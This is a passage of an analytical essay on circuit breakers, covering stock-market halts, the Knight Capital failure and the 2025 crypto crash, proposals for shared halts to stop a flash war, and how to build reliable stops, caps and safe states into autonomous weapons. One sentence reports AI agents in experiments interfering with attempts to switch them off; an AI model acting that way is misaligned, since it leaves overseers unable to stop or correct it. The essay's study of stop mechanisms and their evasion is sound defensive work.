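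Traders anticipate this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist sells early, which lowers the price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of a halt. The effect is negligible far from the threshold. Circuit breakers in the model can still reduce the most extreme daily price swings. Chen and colleagues find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or out of irrational speculation.

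A test of the model used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to track how far the market was from the nearest threshold for a halt. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume increased. These results fit the model, but a market that has fallen by 5 or 6 per cent is usually in turmoil anyway, so the effect of the halt itself is hard to isolate.

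The Chinese evidence is mixed. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of individual shares around the four times the breaker tripped. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold, and the effect was stronger at 7 per cent than at 5. The result held after they allowed for the usual tendency of falling prices to keep falling. Other researchers examined minute-by-minute index prices from 2015 and found that the index did not tend to continue from 5 per cent to 7. They also found that prices were beyond the 5 per cent mark for only about 2 per cent of trading time, which they took as a sign that the thresholds were not too tight. But China had no market-wide breaker in 2015, so those prices cannot show how traders behave when they fear one. Xiang and Lu's evidence is more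 relevant, though it comes from only two days.

Based on the model, the 2017 draft warns that a designer who sets a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, and may set it too tight. Chen recommends setting thresholds that allow for a market's normal volatility, and measuring disorder directly instead of relying on price alone. The length of the halt probably matters too. Hardly anyone would rush to sell to avoid a five-second pause, but many would to avoid being locked in until the next day. The stronger pull that Xiang and Lu found at the 7 per cent threshold is consistent with this.

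### Knight Capital's missing switch

A firm may be unable to stop its own software even when an exchange can halt the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, lost control of its order-routing program for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's staff wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, and a technician copied the code to only seven of the program's eight servers. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg. Years earlier, staff had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. The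 program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the program from trading. The monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

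Technicians then searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the program ran.

The Knight case shows that a stop can come late even when the people in charge have full authority to order it. It was not a two-sided loop, because no rival's software was triggering Knight's. Staff spent most of the delay diagnosing the problem, because Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a program they did not understand. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking such a rule and for lacking an automatic cut-off. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

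### Crypto exchanges with no common halt

A larger failure, in a market with no common circuit breaker, came on 10 October 2025. At 4:50 p.m. Eastern time, with traditional markets closed, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, often with borrowed money. When a trader's losses use up too much of the deposit behind a position, the exchange's software liquidates the position, or closes it by force. These forced sales lower the price, which can trigger more liquidations.

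FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts the liquidations at more than $19 billion in roughly a day. Amberdata, a data vendor, counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 per cent of it within 40 minutes. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counted just over $5 billion. The industry site Proof of Talk reports that a paper from the Financial Stability Institute treats $19 billion as a minimum, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second.

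Each crypto exchange has its own halt system or none, and the law firm Seward & Kissel argues that this lack of uniformity often deepens a fall. The token USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying near a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued traders' collateral mainly at its own prices, so its software liquidated positions that would have survived at other exchanges' prices. Some exchanges' interfaces also froze, which kept traders from adding funds or closing positions while the liquidations continued. By contrast, the E-mini pause in 2010 stopped trades but let people change their orders.

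Some of the exchanges' own safeguards added to the selling. When an exchange cannot sell a failing position and its insurance fund runs out, it closes profitable positions on the other side of the market, a step called auto-deleveraging. Several major exchanges did this on 10 and 11 October, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Some traders had balanced bets on rising prices with bets on falling ones. When the exchanges closed the winning bets on falling prices, these traders sold more to restore the balance, according to Brampton and Judge in *What crypto can learn from traditional finance*.

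The crash may not have been the self-feeding spiral it is commonly described as, at least within a single exchange. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates the loop gain, or how much further forced selling each dollar of forced selling causes, on Hyperliquid, an exchange whose public records show every forced sale. In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33 per cent, and that fall forced roughly $20 million more in sales. The gain was therefore about 0.2, far below 1, the level at which a cascade sustains itself. By this estimate, most of the damage came from the size of the first shock.

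One reason was a fund that took over failing positions directly, which kept them off the open market. It absorbed 63 per cent of the forced selling after the crash began, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma likens the fund to a circuit breaker, but unlike a pause, it lowered the gain while trading continued.

The estimate covers only one exchange, but shared prices link the exchanges, so a sale on one can set off liquidations on another. Garcia Seuma did not measure this wider loop, and its gain could have been higher. To stop it, a halt would have to apply across the linked exchanges, and Brampton and Judge expect it would be extremely difficult to apply shared rules to so many exchanges around the world.

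## Could rival militaries share a circuit breaker?

Rival militaries would have to work together to build a circuit breaker that halts both sides, because neither can switch off the other's weapons. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose this in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They argue that keeping people in the loop may only delay an escalation unless something can halt all sides. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, Gould is a doctoral student in mathematics who used to work for an investment firm, and Hamilton is an Oxford lecturer who has been a bond trader and an artilleryman.

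Their scheme would measure escalation with an index, which might combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every signatory to build a breaker based on this index into its autonomous weapons and AI decision-support software. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers on all sides would trip and temporarily pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

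This is only an outline, with no formula, threshold or length of pause, and its authors suggest that the Pentagon's AI office test breakers in simulations. A lot would depend on how "offensive" is defined. The exchange on the invented border began when a western air defence battery shot down an eastern patrol drone. The breaker would probably leave both running, because the battery is defensive and the drone does surveillance, so the same incident could happen again during the pause. The choice between pausing and scaling back also matters, because a pause leaves the loop gain unchanged, while capping each response at 0.9 times the action it answered would make the exchange fade.

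### The missing arbiter

Scharre raised the main objection in 2016, when he wrote that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'" and that militaries would have to create their own fail-safes. He still held this view in October 2025, telling 80,000 Hours that "there's no good way to do that in warfare". He found the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but did not know how anyone would impose one. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept much of this. They note that the stock exchange, not the traders, trips the breaker, and that combat has no such central control, so they offer the treaty as a substitute.

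I think rival militaries would need more than a trusted referee to share a circuit breaker. An exchange can enforce a halt because every trade on it passes through its own computers, and no one can trade there once they stop matching orders. Each military controls its own weapons, so a referee could announce a pause but would have to rely on both sides to carry it out.

A treaty would therefore need rules that each side finds worth keeping. Horowitz and Scharre call such rules self-enforcing in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). One of their examples is the ban on giving "no quarter". An army that refuses to take prisoners hurts itself, because it encourages its enemies to fight to the end.

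### What would have to work within seconds

Suppose each side's breaker relies on that side's own sensors and trips when they detect firing at ten times the starting level. If the west detects only half of the firing that the east detects, it will measure only five times the starting level when the eastern breaker trips. Eastern weapons then stop, the exchange stops growing, and the western breaker may never trip. Western weapons can keep attacking an opponent that has paused, even though neither side has cheated.

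A treaty could let a signal from either side shut down both sides' automated weapons. But then each side could halt the other's offensive by sending a false signal or by deliberately escalating to trigger a real one. A neutral monitor with its own satellites might be harder to manipulate. This would work only if two hostile militaries agreed to let an outsider shut down their weapons.

Sharing data would be difficult too, because the number and location of a side's forces are what its enemy wants to know. The two sides would also have to agree on what they were counting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states still lack shared definitions of terms as basic as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop".

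Brown, Gould and Hamilton's precedent for cooperation is the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors can examine stockpiles and factories, but a military could change its circuit breaker's software the day after an inspection. Scharre similarly contrasted software with missile silos, which a rival can count from outside. He added that a state may have to expose its weaknesses to prove that it is complying.

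A pause avoids part of this problem. CNAS points out that rivals can observe how an autonomous system behaves even if they cannot read its code. They could therefore see whether the firing has stopped, though perhaps not within seconds. A drone launched just before the pause could hit its target a minute into it, and a victim who missed the launch could not tell whether the attack violated the pause. Cyberattacks are harder to check, since the victim may not know for days that one has happened or who was responsible.

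A military cannot reliably learn whether it is under attack by asking its rival. When Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles in September 1983, Soviet officers could have used the hotline to Washington. But as Scharre observes, the Americans would have denied a real attack too. A rival could likewise say it had paused when it had not.

Jamming is a further difficulty, because a weapon that loses its radio link and has no backup cannot receive an order to pause. CNAS warns that leaders who want a ceasefire may be unable to recall such weapons for some time, and compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought before hearing that their governments had made peace. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends a binding rule that autonomous weapons switch themselves off when they lose contact with their controllers.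 That would stop the stray weapons, but it would also let an enemy use jamming to disable any force without a backup link.

### Would each side keep to the pause?

Even if all of this worked, each side would still have to decide whether its weapons should actually stop. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the west's payoff listed first in each pair.

| | East pauses | East fires |
|---|---|---|
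| **West pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **West fires** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides prefer a joint pause, worth 3 each, to continued fighting, worth 1 each. But the west does better by firing whether the east pauses (4 instead of 3) or fires (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the east, so both fire. Brown, Gould and Hamilton use this game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to explain why an AI built to win battles might escalate, but it applies equally to their circuit breaker.

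The result changes if each side can see a breach and respond to it during the pause. Suppose the payoffs are amounts earned per second over a 60-second pause. If both sides keep to the pause, each earns 3 a second, or 180 in total. A side that fires from the start earns 4 a second until its opponent fires back, and 1 a second after that. If the opponent takes 5 seconds to respond, the side that fired first earns only 75. It earns more than 180 only if the opponent takes more than 40 seconds to respond. If firing at a paused opponent earned 13 a second instead of 4, a response time of more than 10 seconds would be enough.

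A side can still gain by firing in the last 5 seconds of the pause. It gets no reply before the pause ends, so it earns 20 in that time instead of 15. An opponent who expects this has a reason to fire slightly earlier, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier moment, back to the start of the pause.

People in experiments often cooperate anyway. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired laboratory subjects anonymously for 60-second games in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. The subjects played 32 to 36 games, with a new random partner each time. In most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. The rate was less than half that when subjects could change their choice only at eight fixed points, and close to zero when they chose only once. When they could choose every second, the rate was close to that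 in the continuous game.

This is encouraging for a pause without an arbiter, because fast responses largely served the same purpose as one. But no player could destroy a partner's ability to respond, whereas a military that fires first might hit the radars its opponent needs to detect the breach or the launchers it needs to respond.

Fast enforcement can also restart the loop that the pause was supposed to stop, because software that resumes firing as soon as it detects a breach will also do so after a false detection. Suppose each side's software makes such a mistake once every ten minutes on average. A 60-second pause would then have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting its full length, and a ten-minute pause about 14 per cent. Having a person check each alarm would prevent some of these failures but would give a real breach more time to succeed.

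Reducing the gain from a breach avoids that trade-off. If firing at a paused opponent is worth 2 instead of 4, each side does best to pause as long as the other does. Each still does best to fire if it expects the other to fire, so each needs some trust that the other will pause. A side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If being attacked while paused scores −3 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

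Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, reached the same conclusion about states in general. They are more likely to cooperate when they would gain little by exploiting each other and lose little by being exploited. This favours dispersed launchers and spare radars, which a state can acquire without its rival's agreement. A rule may not last if following it is dangerous. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War, which could follow the existing rules on attacking ships only by surfacing and exposing themselves, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

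### Striking before the threshold, or staying below it

A shared breaker could also have a magnet effect, the rush towards a halt that some researchers have found in markets. Suppose the breaker trips when firing reaches ten times its starting level, and it has already reached eight times. A side with fifty drones in reserve may lose the chance to use them within seconds, so it has a reason to launch them all now. The pause would then stop its opponent from firing back while the drones were still on their way. A trading halt stops further trades, but a breaker that cannot recall weapons would not stop those already in flight, so the threshold would not limit the damage.

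This is an inference from markets, and nobody has measured the effect between militaries. A very short pause would give less reason to rush, but five seconds is not long enough for a government to decide anything. A random or secret threshold would make the last moment before a halt harder to predict, but it would also make it harder for either side to check that the other's breaker had tripped when it should have.

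A patient aggressor could avoid triggering the breaker by taking a border post every few days with a handful of drones. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would counter this by designing the index to detect subtler forms of aggression, and they might let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that a defender may suffer short-term tactical defeats, because they think keeping a skirmish from becoming a wider war matters more.

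The reply is only partly convincing. A more sensitive index will also trip the breaker more often for accidents and harmless movements. The exception for proportional responses could allow the loop to restart, because each side judges proportion by its own estimate of what it has suffered. If both overestimate the other's attacks by 20 per cent and respond in exact proportion to those estimates, the gain is 1.2, and the exchange grows as fast as the one the breaker was meant to stop.

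An aggressor might even want the breaker to trip. In one of the essay's scenarios, Chinese paratroopers head for Taiwan. If the breaker tripped just after they landed, it would hold back the counterattack while they dug in. A government that feared this would be reluctant to sign an agreement, even if it wanted to avoid a flash war.

### Firebreaks and one-sided pauses

Some safeguards don't need both sides to stop at once. In September 2026, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called for nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks". *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes these as safeguards within advanced command-and-control systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He had given examples in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026),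 saying that early-warning AI should have no physical connection to launch authority and that AI-assisted software should not choose nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association had earlier recommended that a person carry information from the warning system to the system that authorises nuclear use.

A firebreak of this kind would stop the automated exchange from reaching a nuclear launch without a person's approval, though that person could still be misled. It would not stop the drones on the border. The details are at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up specific options. The three organizations plan to assess these options for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the options would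 work there.

Kimball wants talks, but a state can build a firebreak without them. Scharre made a related point to 80,000 Hours about human control of nuclear weapons. He said a state can adopt a restriction without being able to verify its rivals' restrictions, if it thinks its own is wise whatever they do. Kimball faults the Trump administration for not holding constructive nuclear talks with Beijing or Moscow, so unilateral steps may matter in the near term. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Gryazin recommends that nuclear-armed states start with bilateral crisis protocols and reviews of their own safeguards, without waiting for a treaty.

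A state can also restrain its conventional weapons on its own. CNAS suggests a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them first. This could be stable if every state adopted it. Under this posture, the western battery on the border would not have shot at a drone that had drifted off course, so the exchange would not have begun. The posture helps much less once someone has fired, because both sides' weapons may then fire back.

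At that point a state could pause its own weapons. Some militaries' software may already do something similar for other reasons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes automated warning systems that can pause attacks when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. If the other side's weapons are only reacting, a pause by one side ends the loop. If the attacks continue, the side that paused learns that they are probably more deliberate.

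The payoffs in the table suggest that a short pause of this kind can be worthwhile. Suppose both sides are firing, earning 1 point a second each, and the west stops for 5 seconds, giving up 5 points. If the east responds by stopping too, the west earns 3 points a second instead of 1 for the remaining 55 seconds, a gain of 110. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of that response is above about 5 per cent. If the west would lose 3 points a second by being attacked while paused, the chance has to be above 18 per cent. The calculation does not hold if, in those 5 seconds, the west could lose a radar that it also needs for nuclear warning.

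A mutual pause would protect both sides better than a one-sided pause if it held, but it depends on data both sides accept, working communication links and a rival that stops. A one-sided pause needs none of these, though the rival has to notice it and have weapons that can respond to it. Announcing the rule in advance would help with both, but it would also let an attacker know when the defender's weapons would not fire.

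## How is a stop built into an automated weapon?

A state that wants to pause its forces, with or without its rival's agreement, needs weapons it can reliably stop. To stop one, a person or a machine must notice a fault, decide to stop it, send the command, carry it out and confirm that it worked. Any of these steps can fail, so designers can also build in limits that take effect without a command.

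### Five steps and how they fail

Suppose the western battery on the invented border starts shooting at eastern drones that have merely drifted off course. Its software cannot detect a fault, because it is applying its rules correctly to a wrong classification. The software's confidence in that classification would not reveal the error either. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks identified animals and objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. A monitor that checked only for low confidence would have missed those errors. It would do better to check for signs outside the classifier, such as an unusual rate of fire or targets that no other radar detects.

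Someone with authority then has to decide whether to stop the weapon. Knight Capital's staff lost most of their 45 minutes at this step. A battery commander could have the kind of rule that Knight lacked, such as to cease fire after two shots at targets that only one radar can see and look for the cause afterwards.

*Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (Defense One, 2015) notes that a software "kill switch" works only if the communication links still function and the system still responds to software commands. Jamming can break the link, and a software crash or a hacker can stop the system from responding. A crew standing next to the weapon can disable it by hand, as the operators of an American Patriot battery could after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but a drone 40 kilometres away has no crew beside it to do this.

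Confirmation that a weapon has stopped is easy to neglect. A battery that has gone quiet may have stopped, or it may be reloading, out of contact or destroyed. If western commanders assume it has stopped and tell the east so, the battery's next missile will look like a deliberate breach.

Some illustrative numbers show how these weaknesses combine. If each of the first four steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole stop works only 81 per cent of the time. If it takes 10 seconds to notice the problem, 20 to decide, 2 to send the command and 5 to carry it out, the stop takes 37 seconds. By then an exchange with a gain of 1.2 and a 2-second cycle has grown to about 27 times its starting level. A faster radio would make little difference, because sending the command takes only 2 seconds. An automatic trip would remove the 20 seconds of deciding and limit the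 exchange to about 4 times its starting level.

### What a stopped weapon does next

A safe state is the condition a system enters when it stops, and designers choose it because it does little harm. Some weapons have better safe states than others.

The six eastern drones could either circle where they are or fly home. Circling keeps the mission open, but fuel limits how long they can do it. Drones with 20 minutes of fuel left and a 12-minute flight home can circle for 8 minutes before turning back. On western radar, six drones circling near the border may also look like a force gathering for another attempt. Flying home is easier for the other side to interpret, but if the alarm was false, the drones have to make the whole trip again.

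A ship's missile defence has no comparable option. Defense One reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire automatically under human supervision, such as the American Aegis and Patriot, because some attacks come too fast for people to handle unaided. A missile detected 20 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 300 metres a second would arrive in about 67 seconds, so a 60-second pause would leave the defences about 7 seconds to hit it. The crew can safely switch the system off if the alarm is false, but they may not know whether it is, and switching it off during a real attack may be fatal.

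A partial stop makes more sense here. The system could keep tracking everything but fire without approval only at objects heading for the ship and within 10 kilometres of it. That would spare a stray aircraft passing at a distance, but not one flying straight at the ship.

A shell or unguided rocket in flight has no safe state, because it has no receiver and cannot change course. Designers can give a guided missile a receiver and a command to destroy itself or steer away, but the command has to arrive before impact. If the missile flies for 30 seconds and a stop takes 37 seconds to take effect, a stop ordered at launch is too late. The pause has to come before launch, as it does for intercontinental missiles.

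Handing control back to people can also fail. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the speed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged while the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots recognised within 11 seconds that the speed readings were missing, but then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes the pilots' confusion partly to poor displays and opaque automation. A stop that returns a border exchange to human officers should therefore show them what the machines have been doing.

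### Limits that need no message

Designers or commanders can set some limits before a weapon is released, and these still apply if nobody notices a fault or the radio fails.

| Limit | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The weapon stops attacking after a set period | It can do a lot of damage in that period |
| Area | It does not attack beyond a boundary | False navigation signals can mislead it |
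| Number of engagements | It stops after a set number of shots until a person allows more | Decoys can use up the allowance |
| Expiring authority | It may fire only while a recent permission lasts | Jamming can block the renewal |
| Lost contact | It goes to its safe state when the link fails | An enemy can break the link deliberately |

A limit on area would have interrupted the border exchange when the western software attacked launch sites in the east. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage more directly, and single-use weapons have this cap built in. Scharre contrasts the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for radars and can attack only once, with a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that survives its attacks. An error would lead the Harpy to hit one wrong target, but the drone could repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition.

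Suppose the western battery carries sixteen missiles and fires one every 4 seconds. By the time the stop takes effect at 37 seconds, the battery has fired ten. With a cap of three, it fires three, even if the stop takes an hour. If ten batteries share a software flaw, the cap reduces the total from 100 missiles to 30. A commander who could not tolerate 30 mistaken shots would have to set a limit for the whole force and divide it among the batteries in advance.

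The effect is larger in a two-sided exchange. With a gain of 1.2, a 2-second cycle and one weapon fired at the start, the two sides would fire nearly 1,200 weapons before a 60-second stop took effect. A cap of 20 weapons on each side would limit the total to 40. If only the west had a cap, an eastern force that fired only in response to western fire would stop soon after the west reached its cap.

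In a real raid, the cap slows the battery's fire from 15 missiles a minute to about 10 if a person needs 10 seconds after every third missile to allow three more. An enemy who knows the cap can also send three cheap decoys ahead of the real attack to use up the first three missiles.

Under expiring authority, a weapon stops firing unless someone keeps renewing its permission, whereas the usual default is to keep firing until ordered to stop. If each permission lasts ten minutes, a faulty battery that has lost contact can keep firing for up to ten minutes, and an enemy may have to jam a working battery for just as long to disarm it. Shortening the permission to one minute limits the damage from the faulty battery but makes the working one easier to disarm. Because no duration improves both, a military might choose a short permission for attack drones and a long one for a ship's defences.

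### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such limits is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 version required a time limit but not an area limit. Scharre (2023) points out that the older text said these measures would "ensure" the right behaviour, so the newer requirement is softer.

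The directive also requires that operators receive clear feedback on the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that technicians can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But the directive sets no maximum delay for a stop and no cap on the number of engagements. It also doesn't specify what a weapon must do if it loses contact, although it lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

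The directive excludes some of the systems most likely to take part in a flash war, such as cyber capabilities, where a loop could run fastest, and unarmed vehicles, which could include the patrol drone that started the border exchange. Other autonomous weapons generally need senior approval before development and again before fielding. Defences that protect crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. A battery like the western one might qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, a provision that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. Neither exception removes the rule about ending an engagement or asking the operator.

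*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a broader definition that would treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for a stop because if one drone is grounded, the software can still assign its target to another.

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked what would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

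The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Both requirements are reasonable but hard to meet together, because every working stop is also a way to disable the weapon.

### When most alarms are false

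An automatic stop also has to trip at the right time. Suppose the forces on a border have 10,000 encounters a year, one of which would start a runaway exchange, and the stop trips in 99 per cent of dangerous encounters and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In an average year it will trip about 10 times by mistake (9,999 × 0.001) and 0.99 times correctly. Even with this accuracy, about 10 of every 11 trips are false, because nearly all encounters are harmless. Crews who are used to false trips may override a correct one.

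If their mistakes were unrelated, requiring two such detectors to agree would cut false trips to about one a century, and the breaker would still catch 98 per cent of dangerous encounters. Detectors that use the same radar will often be wrong together, which removes much of the improvement.

Ten false trips a year might be tolerable anyway. If each grounds the western drones for 10 minutes, they lose 100 minutes a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the time, and an attack at a random moment would almost never fall within those minutes. But an enemy can choose when to attack, so the main danger is that the east could learn how to trip the western breaker and do so just before its own drones take off.

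Scharre calls this kind of trick "behavioral hacking", exploiting a system's predictable responses without breaking into it. Senator Gallego's office says he asked the Pentagon a related question, whether it had assessed deliberate efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents. He was concerned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after such incidents.

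A breaker is harder to fool if it measures what its own side's weapons do, such as how many shots they fired in the last minute, instead of what their sensors detect. An enemy could still use decoys to draw those shots. A military can also limit what an enemy gains from a false trip by having the breaker stop attacks but leave air defences running, though an air defence battery fired first in the border exchange.

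### Keeping the stop separate from the weapon

A stop that shares parts with the weapon can fail along with it. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. A stop running on those computers would have failed on all eight aircraft at once. Scharre uses the incident to show that testers can miss a problem even when its trigger is as predictable as crossing the date line.

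A second stop adds less protection if it shares a component with the first, such as a radio link, because both stops fail whenever an enemy jams that link. Two independent stops that each work 81 per cent of the time would both fail in about 4 per cent of cases. If they share a link that works 95 per cent of the time, and each stop still works 81 per cent of the time overall, both fail in about 7 per cent of cases.

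An independent stop would have its own sensor, computer and means of cutting the firing circuit. It should also be simple, because shorter programs tend to contain fewer errors. Scharre cites rates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines for some rigorously tested software. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, while a 1,000-line stop would probably contain none. Independence matters even more for weapons that run on advanced AI, because some AI agents in experiments have interfered with attempts to switch them off.

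Separate safety devices can still work against each other, as they did at Three Mile Island, where the relief valve drained cooling water after the automatic shutdown. Something similar could happen on the border, where the quickest way to stop the western battery may be to cut power to its radar. If that radar also watches for nuclear missiles, the stop blinds the warning officers just as an attack would, and they may not know that their own side caused it. Nearby western drones might treat the silent radar as lost contact and all turn for home, adding to the confusion. It would be safer to cut only the firing circuit, leave the radar on and automatically tell the warning officers about the stop.

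Militaries also have to protect the stop command. Torges (2026) warns in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that automation removes soldiers who might question or refuse a bad order, so one hacked or misused command post could take control of a large part of a force. He draws three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. "Integrity of command" ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders, for example through cryptographic authentication. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one command post can reach and avoids weaknesses shared across the whole force. "Soundness of command" checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to approve them or by allowing refusals on narrow grounds such as illegality.

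Torges's main concern is the misuse of force, but authentication and containment are also useful for stops. Without authentication, an enemy could disarm the battery by sending a forged stop. But if authentication is strict, a genuine stop may fail because the crew cannot produce the right code in time. A military could compromise by letting many people order a one-minute hold but only a few order a longer one.

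Limiting the damage from a stolen code also makes a general halt less reliable. If one command can halt every battery on the border, anyone who steals its code can halt them all. Dividing the batteries into ten equal groups with separate codes would limit a thief with one code to a tenth of the force, but a general halt would then need ten commands. If each command gets through 95 per cent of the time, all ten get through only about 60 per cent of the time. Any group that missed its command would keep firing until it reached its cap or its permission ran out.

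Torges expects militaries to adopt authentication and containment readily because both protect the commander's control of the force. He expects more resistance to checks on the commander's own orders, since the commander typically has to agree to those checks. This reasoning suggests that commanders would welcome a stop that only they can order, but would be much more reluctant to accept a circuit breaker that can trip against their wishes.

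## Can a supervisor step in soon enough and judge well?

A commander who rejects an automatic breaker is relying on people to stop the weapons, and those people need both enough time and good judgement. A battery crew may see at once that a track is wrong and still be too late to stop the missile. A warning officer with twenty minutes may spend them trusting a faulty screen. The delay model answers much of the question of time, because someone who needs 20 seconds to decide cannot keep up with a 2-second cycle. Assessing judgement requires evidence about how people behave, and some of the most relevant comes from nuclear false alarms.

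### Four false warnings

| Warning | Cause | Time available | What exposed the error | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on the live display | 25 to 30 minutes for missiles from Soviet territory, perhaps 3 to 7 from nearby submarines | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Designed |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | Faulty computer chip | As in 1979 | No sensor detections; erratic numbers | Designed, then improvised |
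| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | An estimated 8 to 15 minutes for checks | Too few missiles for a real attack; no radar confirmation | Mostly improvised |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Uncertain; the flight lasted 24 minutes | Tracking showed the rocket flying away | Designed, after advance notice failed |

In November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning centre, had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation got onto the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the software had moved there by itself, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Early press reports had blamed someone for loading the wrong tape.

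Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo that officers had noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and ruled out an attack in under six minutes (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none. The officers could see this because the system sent some sensor data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD. Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, so officers doubted the warning from the start (Union of Concerned Scientists, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

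Brown had a reason to present the system as sound, and the records conflict. According to another National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. Even six minutes could have been too long if the missiles had come from submarines near the coast. A month earlier, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, who wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

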